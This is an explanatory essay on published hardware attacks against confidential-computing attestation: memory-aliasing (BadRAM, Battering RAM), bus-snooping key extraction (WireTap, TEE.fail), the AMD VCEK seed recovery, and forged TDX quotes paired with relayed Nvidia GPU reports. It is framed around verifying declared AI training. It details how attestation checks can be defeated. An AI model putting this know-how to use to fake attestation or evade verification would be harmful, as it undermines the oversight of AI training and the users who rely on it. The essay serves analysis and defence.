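The researchers informed AMD in February 2024 and agreed to keep the attack secret until 10 December. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, published that day, tracks the flaw as CVE-2024-21944. It lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors as affected and gives the firmware versions that fix them, the latest of which date from October 2024.

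AMD's white paper excludes invasive physical attacks, so the company could have declined to act. In a statement that Wilke reprints, AMD said it chose to fix the flaw because the attack was cheap and the remedy relatively easy. At start-up, the new firmware tests how the memory responds to each address bit and acts if the results do not match the SPD data.

Testing address bits is much faster than testing every cell, because a terabyte of memory contains about 17 billion 64-byte lines but 34 bits are enough to number them all. To test a bit, the firmware can write a random value to one address and then read a second address that differs only in that bit. If it finds the same value there, the module is ignoring the bit.

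The fix also adds a bit called ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE to the attestation report. When set, it means the firmware has checked for aliases since the last restart and found none. A verifier should reject reports where the bit isn't set, because the owner decides whether to install the firmware. AMD also recommends modules with a locked SPD chip, but this doesn't stop an owner who can remove the lock.

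AMD rated the flaw's severity at 5.3 out of 10, based on a high impact on integrity and no impact on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating is hard to reconcile with the stolen disk key. Although the attack does not directly decrypt the virtual machine's memory, an attacker who can replace the software and still pass attestation can receive the customer's secrets.

### Battering RAM and the limits of a start-up check

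The BadRAM paper had warned that an attacker with suitable hardware could get past a start-up check by waiting for it to finish. Researchers had already built a DDR3 prototype that redirected memory accesses, though only at low speeds.

In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built such a device for DDR4. Their interposer changes the signals on the memory's address lines while the server is running, according to the abstract of their talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference (reproduced in cysecstream, 2026). KU Leuven put the cost at under 50 euros.

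Now suppose a module actually has sixteen cells and its configuration data is correct. During startup, the interposer passes all four address bits through unchanged, and the firmware detects sixteen separate cells. Later, the interposer forces the first bit to 0. When the processor requests address 1101, the module receives 0101 and selects that cell. As in BadRAM, the hypervisor can now reach the virtual machine's data through an address of its own. Releasing the bit restores normal operation.

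The interposer can be cheap because it only has to alter a few address signals. Software on the server, not the interposer, reads and records the data through the alias, using the processor's own memory controller. An attacker therefore needs control of the host's software as well as the interposer.

On AMD servers, the new bit in the attestation report does not protect against Battering RAM. The firmware runs its check, finds no aliases and sets ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, which stays set after the interposer creates an alias. The researchers bypassed attestation on SEV-SNP systems with up-to-date firmware. AMD had patched BadRAM but declined to patch this attack. Intel's start-up check protected scalable SGX against BadRAM, but it also cannot detect aliases that an interposer creates after the check has run.

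### Shared and separate keys

Battering RAM had worse consequences for SGX than for SEV-SNP, mainly because the two use encryption keys differently. Johnson and colleagues state that the processor encrypts all SGX enclaves with the same key. They did not consider this a weakness, because SGX keeps enclaves apart with access rules and uses encryption only to protect data outside the processor package. Once an alias bypasses the access rules, however, encryption with a shared key does not keep the enclaves apart.

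With AES-XTS, two enclaves that use the same physical address at different times share the tweak as well as the key, so ciphertext from the first enclave decrypts correctly in the second.

An owner who wants to read a secret in a victim enclave can write an enclave of their own. The owner controls the operating system, which decides which enclave occupies which page. If the owner puts the victim's old ciphertext back in a page that now belongs to the owner's enclave, the processor decrypts it and gives that enclave the secret. The owner can also restore data that their own enclave encrypted to a page belonging to the victim, which will read it as its own. The ownership bit does not prevent either attack, because both enclaves are inside the protected region.

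Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM provides "arbitrary read/write access" to SGX-protected memory and that attackers can use it against attestation keys. The researchers extracted an SGX provisioning key, the secret used to derive the machine's PCK. Someone with that key can certify their own attestation key and use it to sign quotes for software that never ran. They can do this even on a different computer, long after removing the interposer.

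SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine a separate memory key. If the owner copies one virtual machine's ciphertext into another's memory, it decrypts to random bytes, even at the same address. The owner can still restore a virtual machine's own old data, but this does not reveal its contents.

The guest contexts are the exception. The Secure Processor encrypts them all with one key, so a measurement from a genuine virtual machine could replace that of a backdoored one. Separate keys would have blocked this replay between virtual machines, but the owner could still have restored older data within a single virtual machine.

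The two results call for different responses from a verifier. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge quotes for servers that don't exist until Intel revokes the key's certificate. On AMD, the attestation key stays in the chip, so each false report has to come from a real server whose owner replaced the measurement during launch. Revocation doesn't solve this problem because the owner hasn't stolen a key.

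### How far the results reach

Battering RAM has been shown to work only on DDR4 memory, but most confidential GPUs have hosts that use DDR5. TDX requires at least a fourth-generation Xeon, and those processors use DDR5, as do AMD's fourth-generation EPYC processors. The owner of a typical Hopper or Blackwell server therefore could not simply install the $50 device.

The BadRAM team altered the SPD data of DDR5 modules, but ran their attack on SEV-SNP on a DDR4 server. AMD still listed its fourth-generation processors, which use DDR5, as affected, so it evidently thought the attack could work on them. With the current firmware installed, the start-up check should catch it.

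SecurityWeek reported that the researchers thought a more advanced interposer could extend Battering RAM to DDR5. DDR5 runs faster and sends commands and addresses over the same wires in successive clock cycles. Forcing one wire to 0 would therefore corrupt commands as well as addresses, so the interposer would have to change the signal at exactly the right moment. The higher speed and shared wires make the attack harder to engineer, but they don't provide freshness.

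TDX's optional message authentication code (MAC) would be a further obstacle. Software that writes through an alias cannot choose the MAC, so it could restore old ciphertext but not the matching old MAC. To restore both, the owner would need an interposer that records and replays memory contents, which would be much more complex than one that only changes addresses. A server that relies only on the ownership bit would not have this protection.

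Attackers might also be able to exploit memory on separate expansion cards. In a bachelor's thesis at Lübeck, *Analyzing the Security Implications of the CXL.mem Protocol*, Boje experimentally created aliases in memory attached through CXL, a standard for connecting memory and other devices to processors. Boje distinguishes this test from a real attack and discusses aliases that appear at runtime as a possible future threat.

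Both attacks also require physical access, except in unusual cases where software can rewrite an unlocked SPD chip or an attacker controls the BIOS. In a rented data centre, guards and inspections reduce the risk. An inspector might notice an interposer attached to a DIMM, or find that a module reports twice the capacity on its label. But an owner who learns of the inspection in advance can remove the interposer or replace the module.

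When the owner is the suspect, the lack of a DDR5 demonstration therefore matters more than the need for physical access. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated an attack on DDR5 servers in October 2025, but their interposer only recorded bus traffic and did not redirect addresses.

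## Experiments that only watch the memory bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

The processor cannot detect an interposer that only records traffic. The interposer creates no alias for a start-up check to find and alters no data for an authentication code to detect. The server works normally while the owner collects ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues found that operators of services built on TEEs often dismissed physical attacks because they thought such attacks required a laboratory and expensive equipment.

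### The $170,000 estimate

The usual figure for that equipment was $170,000, which comes from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019; presented at USENIX Security 2020). Their attack, Membuster, used the addresses on the memory bus and ignored the data. Ordinary memory modules cannot decrypt anything, so the processor must send them addresses in readable form even when it encrypts the data. Those addresses often depend on what a program is looking up. By watching a single run, Lee and colleagues recovered most of the sensitive data from a spell checker and Memcached, a program that keeps frequently requested data in memory.

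Recording the ciphertext would have gained them little, because they attacked classic SGX, whose version counters produce new ciphertext at every write. Once Intel removed the counters to build scalable SGX, the data on the bus became worth recording too.

The $170,000 was also the highest of three prices. Lee and colleagues found one recording device for sale at that price and two others for rent, at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. The $170,000 device had far more storage. At a typical DDR4 speed, the processor sent nearly 5 gigabytes of commands and addresses every second, so this device could hold about 14 seconds of traffic and the $6,500 rental less than one second. Even so, an attacker who needed a recorder for a month could have rented one for under 4 per cent of the $170,000 that people later quoted. Lee and colleagues considered the cost manageable for someone with a strong motive.

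### Two attacks for under $1,000

In autumn 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on scalable SGX. About a month later, on 28 October, TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended the method to newer servers. Several of them had also worked on WireTap. The two attacks on Intel processors compare as follows.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
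| Processor | Third-generation Xeon | Fifth-generation Xeon |
| TEE | SGX | SGX and TDX |
| Key extracted | Attestation key | PCK |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Reported duration | 45 minutes | 3 minutes |

Much of the saving came from slowing down the server's memory. Lee and colleagues had already noted that an attacker can lower its speed to suit the recorder. According to *From WireTap to TEE.fail*, an analysis by He for the digital-asset company Safeheron, the WireTap and TEE.fail researchers did this and could then use old second-hand equipment. They also didn't need to record for long, because they controlled the operating system and could choose when the enclave ran. Chuang and colleagues write that a hobbyist with simple tools could build their interposer.

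DDR5 made the attack harder in one respect. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX, which on DDR5 means sixteen separate channels, and the interposer could watch only one. But the operating system decides where each page of memory goes, so the researchers could place the pages they wanted to watch on that channel. The attack therefore needs control of the host's software as well as physical access, and a chip owner has both.

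The durations come from press reports. SecurityWeek reported that the WireTap team extracted a key within 45 minutes, and Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, called TEE.fail a three-minute attack. Chuang and colleagues' summary of TEE.fail gives no duration, but it does say that they needed to observe only one signing operation, which is more informative.

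For a technician who has to work unnoticed in a rented data centre, the difference between 3 and 45 minutes could decide whether the attack is possible. Goodin reports that one version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase for this reason. An owner does not need to hide and can use a larger device. Time would matter to an owner mainly if the verifier kept a list of registered servers and required a quote from each, because each server has its own PCK to extract. Extracting the keys of 1,000 servers one after another would take 750 hours, or about a month of continuous work, at 45 minutes each, and 50 hours at 3 minutes each. Opening the servers would add to both totals, but a company or state that owns 1,000 AI servers could manage either.

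The researchers tested a fifth-generation Xeon, but Intel lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected too. According to Goodin, TEE.fail works against every Intel processor that supported TDX at the time. It therefore works against the Intel hosts of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, unlike the $50 Battering RAM device.

### Why encrypted memory gives away a signing key

Both attacks depend on AES-XTS being deterministic. The researchers tested this on an SGX server. In He's account, an enclave repeatedly changed a value in memory and then restored it, and the original ciphertext reappeared on the bus each time. Chuang and colleagues found that TDX encrypts memory the same way.

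This does not directly expose a secret key in memory. A 16-byte block of a random key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, too many for anyone to collect every ciphertext. But if the observer knows that a block must hold one of 16 particular values, they need only 16 ciphertexts. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. Software produces such data when it signs something.

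Intel's attestation uses a standard signature method called ECDSA, which works with points on a mathematical curve. A fixed rule for addition combines any two points into a third. The starting point *G* is public, and *k*·*G* means *k* copies of *G* added together. A computer can easily compute *k*·*G* from *k*, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *k* from *k*·*G*.

In the usual notation, *d* is the secret signing key, *h* is the hash of the message, and *n* is a large public number. To sign, the software picks a random number *k* that it will use only once. It computes *r* from the first coordinate of *k*·*G*, and then

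*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which the software publishes with the message. Someone who also learns *k* can rearrange the formula to find the secret key:

*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*

Take a toy example with *n* = 23, *k* = 7, *r* = 5, *h* = 11 and *s* = 8. An observer who has worked out that *k* is 7 computes

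*d* = (8·7 − 11) / 5 = 45 / 5 = 9 mod 23

Putting *d* = 9 into the signing formula gives (11 + 5·9) / 7 = 56 / 7 = 8, which matches *s*. (These divisions come out even. When they don't, dividing *a* by *b* mod *n* means finding the whole number below *n* that, when multiplied by *b*, leaves the same remainder as *a* after division by *n*.) With such a small *n*, the observer could also have tried all 22 possible keys. In Intel's signatures *n* has 256 bits, so trying every key is infeasible, but the formula is just as easy to use.

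The number *k* also has 256 bits, so no dictionary could hold every possible value. *k* leaks because the software handles it in small pieces. Adding *G* to itself one step at a time would take far too long, so the software prepares a table of multiples of *G* and looks up one piece of *k* at a time. If each piece is 4 bits long, the table has 16 entries, from 0·*G* to 15·*G*, and *k* takes 64 lookups. At each lookup, the software multiplies its running total by 16 and adds the entry. If *k* were 39, or 0010 0111 in binary, the software would look up 2·*G*, multiply by 16 to get 32·*G*, and add 7·*G*.

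Cryptographers have long known that these lookups can leak the secret. If the software reads only the entry it needs, someone watching addresses, as Lee and colleagues did, can tell which entry it was. Careful programmers therefore write constant-time code, which performs the same steps at the same addresses whatever the secret is. For example, the software might read all 16 entries at every lookup and keep the right one, so that the timing and the addresses reveal nothing about *k*.

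But the software still has to put the chosen entry somewhere, and the contents of that location depend on *k*. If they cross the memory bus, the observer sees one of 16 ciphertexts. Four lookups might look like this, with each letter in the last column standing for a ciphertext:

| Lookup | Piece of *k* | Chosen entry | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0010 | 2·*G* | *M* |
| 2 | 0111 | 7·*G* | *Q* |
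| 3 | 0010 | 2·*G* | *M* |
| 4 | 1100 | 12·*G* | *V* |

An observer whose dictionary matches *M* with 2·*G*, *Q* with 7·*G* and *V* with 12·*G* can read off the first 16 bits of *k*. After 64 lookups they have all of *k* and can use the formula to calculate *d*. Anyone can compute the table entries, since they are multiples of *G*. The dictionary is easier to compile on SGX because enclaves share a memory key, so an entry at a given address has the same ciphertext whichever enclave writes it.

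Intel's software uses a slightly different table. According to He, its pieces are 5 bits long and can be negative, so there are 33 possible values, from −16·*G* to 16·*G*. Each signature takes about 52 lookups, and the weakness is the same.

Timing attacks often have to combine many signatures because each one gives only a little information, whereas here each lookup gives an exact match. Picking a new *k* for every signature does not prevent the attack if the observer needs only one signature.

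### Intel's chain from root certificate to quote

How much the owner can do with a stolen key depends on where the key sits in Intel's chain of certificates. From the top, as He sets it out, the chain runs like this:

| Key | Who or what uses it | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Intel | The certificate of Intel's platform authority |
| Platform authority's key | Intel | The PCK certificate of each machine |
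| PCK | Provisioning Certification Enclave on the machine | The certificate of an attestation key |
| Attestation key | Quoting enclave on the machine | Quotes |

Intel holds the first two keys and can guard them on its own premises. The other two are ECDSA keys used on the owner's server, inside enclaves whose data can reach the server's memory modules.

TDX attestation relies on an SGX enclave. *PAL*M* (2026) describes how a virtual machine requests a *TDX report* from the TDX Module, and the processor protects the measurements in it with a message authentication code. A quoting enclave, which is itself an SGX enclave, then signs the report to produce a TDX quote. The authentication code protects the report only on its way to that enclave, so it doesn't stop someone who can forge the enclave's signature.

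WireTap extracted the attestation key at the bottom of the chain, which let the researchers sign SGX quotes as one quoting enclave. TEE.fail extracted the PCK, one link higher. Chuang and colleagues point out that SGX and TDX attestation rely on the same Provisioning Certification Enclave. Its PCK certifies the attestation keys for both, so one stolen PCK is enough to forge both kinds of quote. The TEE.fail researchers generated their own attestation keys and certified them with the PCK. No Intel enclave had ever held these keys, but their certificates chained to Intel's root.

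### Forged quotes at the UpToDate level

Verifiers can also check whether a machine has its security updates. Intel gives its best status, UpToDate, to machines whose firmware and configuration are current. When researchers find an ordinary flaw, Intel releases an update, and verifiers can use the status to reject machines that have not installed it.

Requiring the newest firmware does not stop TEE.fail, because Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from a machine that was already UpToDate. Quotes forged with that key carry the same status. The researchers believe they were the first to extract an attestation key from an UpToDate TDX system.

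As with the SGX key that Battering RAM exposed, the forger can use the stolen PCK on a different computer. Goodin notes that even a machine with another manufacturer's processor could pass itself off as an Intel TEE. Chuang and colleagues illustrate the point with a drawing of a forged statement, "I am a 1000% Real Genuine TDX CVM". (CVM is short for confidential virtual machine.)

A forged quote can contain a measurement that no real software would produce and still have a valid signature. A verifier who compares measurements with an approved list would reject that quote, so a dishonest owner would copy a measurement from the list.

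Suppose the owner in the training example extracts a server's PCK in February and removes the interposer. From March to June, the owner trains an undeclared model on that server with no TEE protection and answers each of the verifier's requests with a forged quote. An inspection in April would find no suspicious equipment.

Intel can revoke a PCK certificate, but first someone has to learn that the key has been copied. A thief who publishes the key or uses it carelessly might reveal the copying. An owner who copies their own server's key and uses it only in quotes that appear to come from that server is much harder for the verifier to detect.

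Chuang and colleagues went on to use forged TDX quotes against realistic deployments, including one that relied on Nvidia's GPU attestation.

### What TEE.fail extracted from an AMD server

The AMD result is narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it was running inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 EPYC processor. They did not extract the key that signs attestation reports. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) accordingly describes the damage as a loss of confidentiality for encrypted data at runtime. Goodin's statement that after the attack "Confidential Compute, SEV-SNP, and TDX/SDX can no longer be trusted" combines quite different findings.

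The server had Ciphertext Hiding, but the interposer read the ciphertext from the bus. OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code did not protect the signing key, for the same reason as on Intel. AMD's separate memory key for each virtual machine did not prevent the leak either, because the repetitions occur within a single virtual machine.

The owner still cannot use an OpenSSL key to sign a false attestation report, but they may be able to get a false log accepted with a genuine report. Suppose the approved logging software creates a signing key pair at start-up and has the AMD Secure Processor include the public key in the attestation report. The verifier checks the report, concludes that the approved software holds the private key, and then trusts any log signed with it. If the owner extracts the private key from memory, they can sign a false log and attach the genuine AMD report, which will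 pass every check.

Nobody has demonstrated this against a training log, and it would be more trouble for the owner than stealing a PCK. If the software creates a new key every time it starts, the owner must extract each one separately with the interposer in place, which gives an inspector more chances to find the interposer. The logging software's designers could also change how it signs so that the values it handles do not repeat in memory, but they would need to know about the problem and apply the same care to every other secret the software uses. Chuang and colleagues also took an application's own key directly from an SGX enclave, without using the stolen PCK, so protecting Intel's attestation enclaves alone would not be enough.

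### AMD's attestation key and the EPYC Milan result

AMD's attestation key belongs to the Secure Processor. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that recovered the secret from which the key is derived on EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP.

The key is called the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). AMD designed it to address a weakness in the first versions of SEV, which gave each chip one fixed endorsement key. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and then forge reports that listed the newest firmware version. Updating the firmware did not help, since the key stayed the same.

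AMD solved this by giving each firmware version a different key. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed, *x*<sub>255</sub>, and applies a hash function *H* again and again:

*x*<sub>254</sub> = *H*(*x*<sub>255</sub>), *x*<sub>253</sub> = *H*(*x*<sub>254</sub>), and so on down to *x*<sub>0</sub>

Firmware with security version 10 gets its key from *x*<sub>10</sub>, which is 245 hashes below the root. A hash is easy to compute but not to reverse. Someone who breaks version 10 can therefore work out *x*<sub>9</sub> and everything below it, but not *x*<sub>11</sub>. When AMD releases version 11, verifiers can insist on the new key and shut the attacker out. (The actual design repeats this for three layers of firmware, each with its own version number.)

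The scheme depends on keeping *x*<sub>255</sub> secret, because everything else is derived from it. The seed is stored in the chip's fuses, and only the first program to run on the Secure Processor, which AMD builds into the silicon, is supposed to read it.

Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who controls the host's software and can replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand such an attacker. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. They then found that the chip stopped software from reading the secret fuses but did not properly restrict writing to them, which let them recover the seed. With the seed, they could forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. They reported the two flaws to AMD in January and April 2026.

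For a verifier, this is the AMD equivalent of a stolen PCK, except that there is no interposer to find at any stage. But Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, an older generation that uses DDR4 memory, and they do not claim that it works on the Zen 5 processors that Chuang and colleagues tested.

The result also changes less for a chip owner than for a cloud customer. Shen and Qin recount that Buhren and colleagues had already extracted such seeds in 2021, on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3, the design used in Milan, by disturbing the chip's power supply at a precise moment. That generally means opening the server, which an owner could have done five years earlier, but a cloud customer could assume the data centre's guards would prevent it. On Milan, customers can no longer rely on this, because the software-only attack doesn't require a hostile administrator to touch the machine.

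## Forged attestations tested on running services and on Nvidia GPUs

Someone with a stolen PCK can sign quotes for virtual machines that do not exist. Chuang and colleagues tested whether TDX-based software from the blockchain industry would accept such quotes. One of the systems, dstack, also checks Nvidia GPUs, so its users depend on both a TDX quote and a GPU attestation report, as a verifier of AI training would.

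Blockchain services also resemble a governance scheme in how they treat operators. Many of them let anyone add a server, anywhere, as long as its attestation passes. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain applications use TEEs because their users do not want to trust the operator at all.

### How a virtual machine takes control of a GPU

Nvidia has published overviews of its confidential mode but few details. Gu and colleagues pieced together how it works by adding monitoring code to the open-source parts of the driver, recording what passed between the driver and an H100, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. They assigned one GPU to one confidential virtual machine.

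When the GPU starts in confidential mode, an internal firewall shuts out the host, which can normally read and change the GPU's settings through a range of PCIe addresses. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in this range. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and the researchers called on Nvidia to explain what these positions do. The firewall also keeps the host out of the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.

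The driver and the GPU then agree on their shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Thirty-two of these keys protect the copy engines, which move data into and out of the GPU. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, a 2025 assessment by the Athens security company CENSUS, also found 44 keys in use.

Next, the checking program in the virtual machine obtains and checks the GPU's signed report. It also queries an Nvidia online service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. If the checks pass, the virtual machine can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, which allows it to accept work. Edgeless Systems, a company that sells confidential computing software, says the key agreement comes after this check. But it came first in Gu and colleagues' trace, and Nvidia's 2023 white paper on the H100 also covers the two steps in that order. The order matters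 little as long as the driver sends no secrets before the check has passed.

The virtual machine checks the GPU, but Gu and colleagues describe no step in which the GPU checks the virtual machine or the CPU.

Once the GPU is ready, the driver can send it code and data. The CPU does not let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each item and puts it in a shared buffer outside that memory. A copy engine fetches the item, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way.

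This channel protects against replay, unlike the CPU's own memory encryption. Both ends keep a counter and advance it with every message, so the GPU rejects an old message that someone sends again. Intel's link between two processors uses counters in the same way.

Gu and colleagues did find gaps in the channel. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the headers readable, including the pointers that show which command comes next. Someone who controls the host could change the pointers, and so might repeat, reorder or drop commands, but could not write new ones. The researchers reported this to Nvidia. The most important traffic carries the training data and the programs that run on the GPU. Nvidia has not released the source code for the part of the driver that handles this traffic, so the researchers could not examine it in the same detail.

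An owner who can forge a TDX quote does not need any of these gaps, because they can run the software at the CPU's end of the channel outside a TEE and access its keys and data.

### What Nvidia encrypts on Hopper and Blackwell

Published accounts disagree about which parts of this system are encrypted, especially the GPU's memory. In *C8s*, Asad and colleagues write that confidential mode "extends hardware-level memory encryption to GPU VRAM", the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid also describe data in the B200's memory as encrypted. But Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them.

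On Hopper, the evidence favours Gu and colleagues. They followed the data to the point where the GPU decrypts it into the protected region, and Edgeless Systems also says that everything inside an H100 is in plaintext from then on. The firewall protects the data from software, and the sealed package protects it from probes. Gu and colleagues' "have to" is too strong as a general rule, since CPUs can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it inside the chip for processing, but it does describe Hopper. *C8s* presents a design for server clusters and reports no test of GPU memory.

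It is less clear whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Nvidia says in its release notes that the single-GPU mode encrypts traffic to external video memory. That description fits the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit on the circuit board, where someone could reach them. The B200 has its memory inside the GPU package, and Nvidia does not say in the notes whether the GPU encrypts data there. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode hardly slowed computation inside the GPU, but this does not settle the question, because dedicated hardware could encrypt memory without a noticeable delay. They also did not set out to test security.

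Gu and colleagues have more direct evidence for the PCIe link. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to the host, they counted 17,505 calls to a decryption routine, which together processed 8.44 gibibytes. Nvidia has designed a way to encrypt PCIe traffic in hardware and give the GPU direct access to the virtual machine's memory, but they report that the driver current in early 2026 still used shared buffers on both generations.

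Encryption of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, differs between the generations. Nvidia's first confidential-computing software for Hopper gave each virtual machine only one GPU, and a firewall kept other GPUs out of that GPU's protected memory. When Nvidia extended the system to eight GPUs, in a mode called Protected PCIe, it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Nvidia says it encrypts NVLink on servers with eight B200 or B300 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid's results are consistent with this, since they traced the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs.

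| | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell B200, eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data sent over NVLink | No access to protected memory | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data in GPU memory | Plaintext behind a firewall | Plaintext behind a firewall | Not established |

An owner who wants to deceive a verifier would be most interested in the table's cell for NVLink on an eight-GPU Hopper server. Gu and colleagues warn that someone who can tap the links or the switches might read or alter what the GPUs send each other. During training, this includes the numbers that the GPUs combine to update the model. The dstack test did not use this weakness or any other in the table.

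### What the GPU signs

The GPU's certificates identify it as a particular chip made by Nvidia. Its signed report covers its firmware, driver version and configuration, and includes the verifier's challenge. Neither the certificates nor the report identifies the virtual machine using the GPU or the CPU that virtual machine runs on. A GPU would return the same report to the approved training software as to any other program able to request one. CENSUS also notes that the report does not reflect the "ready" state or show whether the driver is trustworthy, even though the driver sets up the encrypted session. CENSUS concludes that the verifier has to check the driver through the CPU's attestation.

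The connection between the two chips therefore depends on software. The verifier relies on the approved program identified in the CPU's quote to request a report from the attached GPU and forward that report unchanged.

As long as the CPU's attestation is sound, this works reasonably well. Suppose the owner secretly connects the virtual machine to a different genuine GPU in another room. The approved program will check that GPU, agree on keys with it and encrypt the training data so only that GPU can read it. The verifier may be wrong about where the GPU is, but the owner still cannot read the data or change the training program. The missing connection becomes a serious problem when the owner can forge the CPU's quote, because the verifier then has no reason to think the approved program is running at all.

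### The dstack test

Phala Network, a blockchain company, makes dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines. Developers can use it to deploy programs packaged as Docker containers, a standard format, with very few changes. A user can then ask for a TDX quote and, if the server has a confidential GPU, an Nvidia report.

Chuang and colleagues attacked two applications that rely on dstack. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, web pages in which people write and run code. The other is a chat interface for a large language model. Both workloads ran without any TEE protection while the server passed the checks. The server presented a TDX quote that the researchers had forged with a stolen PCK, along with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

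The machine's operator could have read every message sent through the chat interface, even though users would have seen evidence that this was impossible. Chuang and colleagues say that the forged quotes defeat TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack, because the applications all depend on the same attestation.

Each of the two reports passes the verifier's four checks:

| Check | Forged TDX quote | Relayed GPU report |
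|---|---|---|
| Certificates lead back to the vendor | Yes, through the stolen PCK | Yes |
| Signature matches the certified key | Yes | Yes |
| Contains the verifier's latest challenge | Yes, the forger included it | Yes, the other GPU signed it |
| Measurements are on the approved list | Yes, the forger copied them | Yes, the other GPU is in order |

Neither report describes the machine that is doing the work, and none of the four checks would reveal this.

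A fresh challenge prevents the reuse of an old report, but it does not prevent the relay. It shows that a GPU signed the report after the verifier chose the number, but not which computer the GPU was in. A dishonest server can forward the number to a second machine and return the fresh report that the second machine's GPU signs.

Mixing the virtual machine's public key into the challenge would not help either, because the GPU signs whatever number it receives without checking what the number represents. The second machine's GPU would sign the combined number too, and its report would appear to the verifier to belong with the quote. To rule out a relay, the GPU would have to include something it had established itself, such as the identity of the chip at the other end of its encrypted session.

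With a forged quote, the owner could still run unprotected software on the CPU and connect it to a real GPU in the same server. The GPU's report of a session with the local machine would be accurate, but the forged quote would falsely show that the software was in a TEE. Nobody has published a test of this arrangement, and Nvidia requires a CPU with TDX or SEV for confidential mode. But Nvidia's GPU report has no field that shows whether the virtual machine connected to the GPU was protected. A hardware connection between CPU and GPU would stop the relay only if the owner also could not extract the CPU's identity key.

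Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, and they did not need to change its firmware or decrypt its traffic. An attacker can use a stolen PCK on any computer, but without a GPU's key they must relay reports from a real confidential GPU that is switched on, properly configured and able to respond at that moment.

The limit would matter to the owner in the training example if the verifier kept a register of GPUs. Each GPU has its own certificate, so if an owner declared 1,000 GPUs and used one to answer for all of them, the verifier would notice the repeated chip. The owner would need a report from each of the 1,000 chips. The owner has those chips, but would have difficulty using them for undeclared training at the same time. Changing a GPU's mode requires a reset, so switching out of confidential mode and back for each challenge would interrupt the training. Running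 the undeclared work in confidential mode, under unprotected software on the host, would avoid the interruptions if this proved possible.

Chuang and colleagues did not attack a governance system or forge a record of a long training run on many servers. Users of the applications they attacked saw only what the server sent over the network, while a regulator could also send inspectors or measure how much power the building draws. But the researchers did show that if the CPU quote is forged, a valid GPU report is not evidence of what software the server is running. A training log would have the same weakness if the verifier trusted it only because the CPU quote and GPU report had passed verification.

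### The same checks on Google Cloud

In April 2025, six months before TEE.fail, CENSUS examined the same combination of reports without trying to forge either. It rented early-access Google Cloud servers with H100 GPUs and fourth-generation Intel Xeon processors. Intel's Trust Authority service was supposed to check the CPU and GPU together, but compatibility problems kept it from working on Google's servers at the time, so CENSUS joined the two attestations itself.

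In its procedure, the client first sends the server a random number. The server creates a new key pair and a certificate, and obtains a TDX quote that contains both the random number and a hash of the certificate. The client checks the quote and opens an encrypted connection, checking that the server uses the same certificate. Over this connection, the server returns the result of the GPU's attestation, signed by an Nvidia service. If this result is also valid, the client uploads the work.

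The certificate ensures that the client is still talking to the server that supplied the quote, so an outsider cannot intervene between the two checks. It does not link that server to a particular GPU. A forger could create their own certificate, put its hash in a forged quote, and supply a GPU result from anywhere, and all of the client's checks would pass.

In CENSUS's procedure, the server also chooses the challenge, which is the number the GPU signs. This is harmless unless the server's software is malicious, in which case it can reuse an old number and the client cannot tell when the GPU signed it. If the client chose the number instead, a malicious server would at least have to relay the request to a working GPU, as in the dstack test.

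CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. This is compatible with the results of TEE.fail, because CENSUS tested the software on computers that Google kept in its own buildings and had no access to the memory bus. CENSUS also wrote that only Intel could access the private half of a machine's PCK, but in October Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with the machine could extract it.

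That statement came from a different concern, which still applies. Intel can work out each machine's PCK, so it could sign an altered quote that would pass every check. CENSUS considered this unlikely. A company that buys Intel processors presumably agrees, but a state might not if it relied on quotes to check on a rival state where Intel operates.

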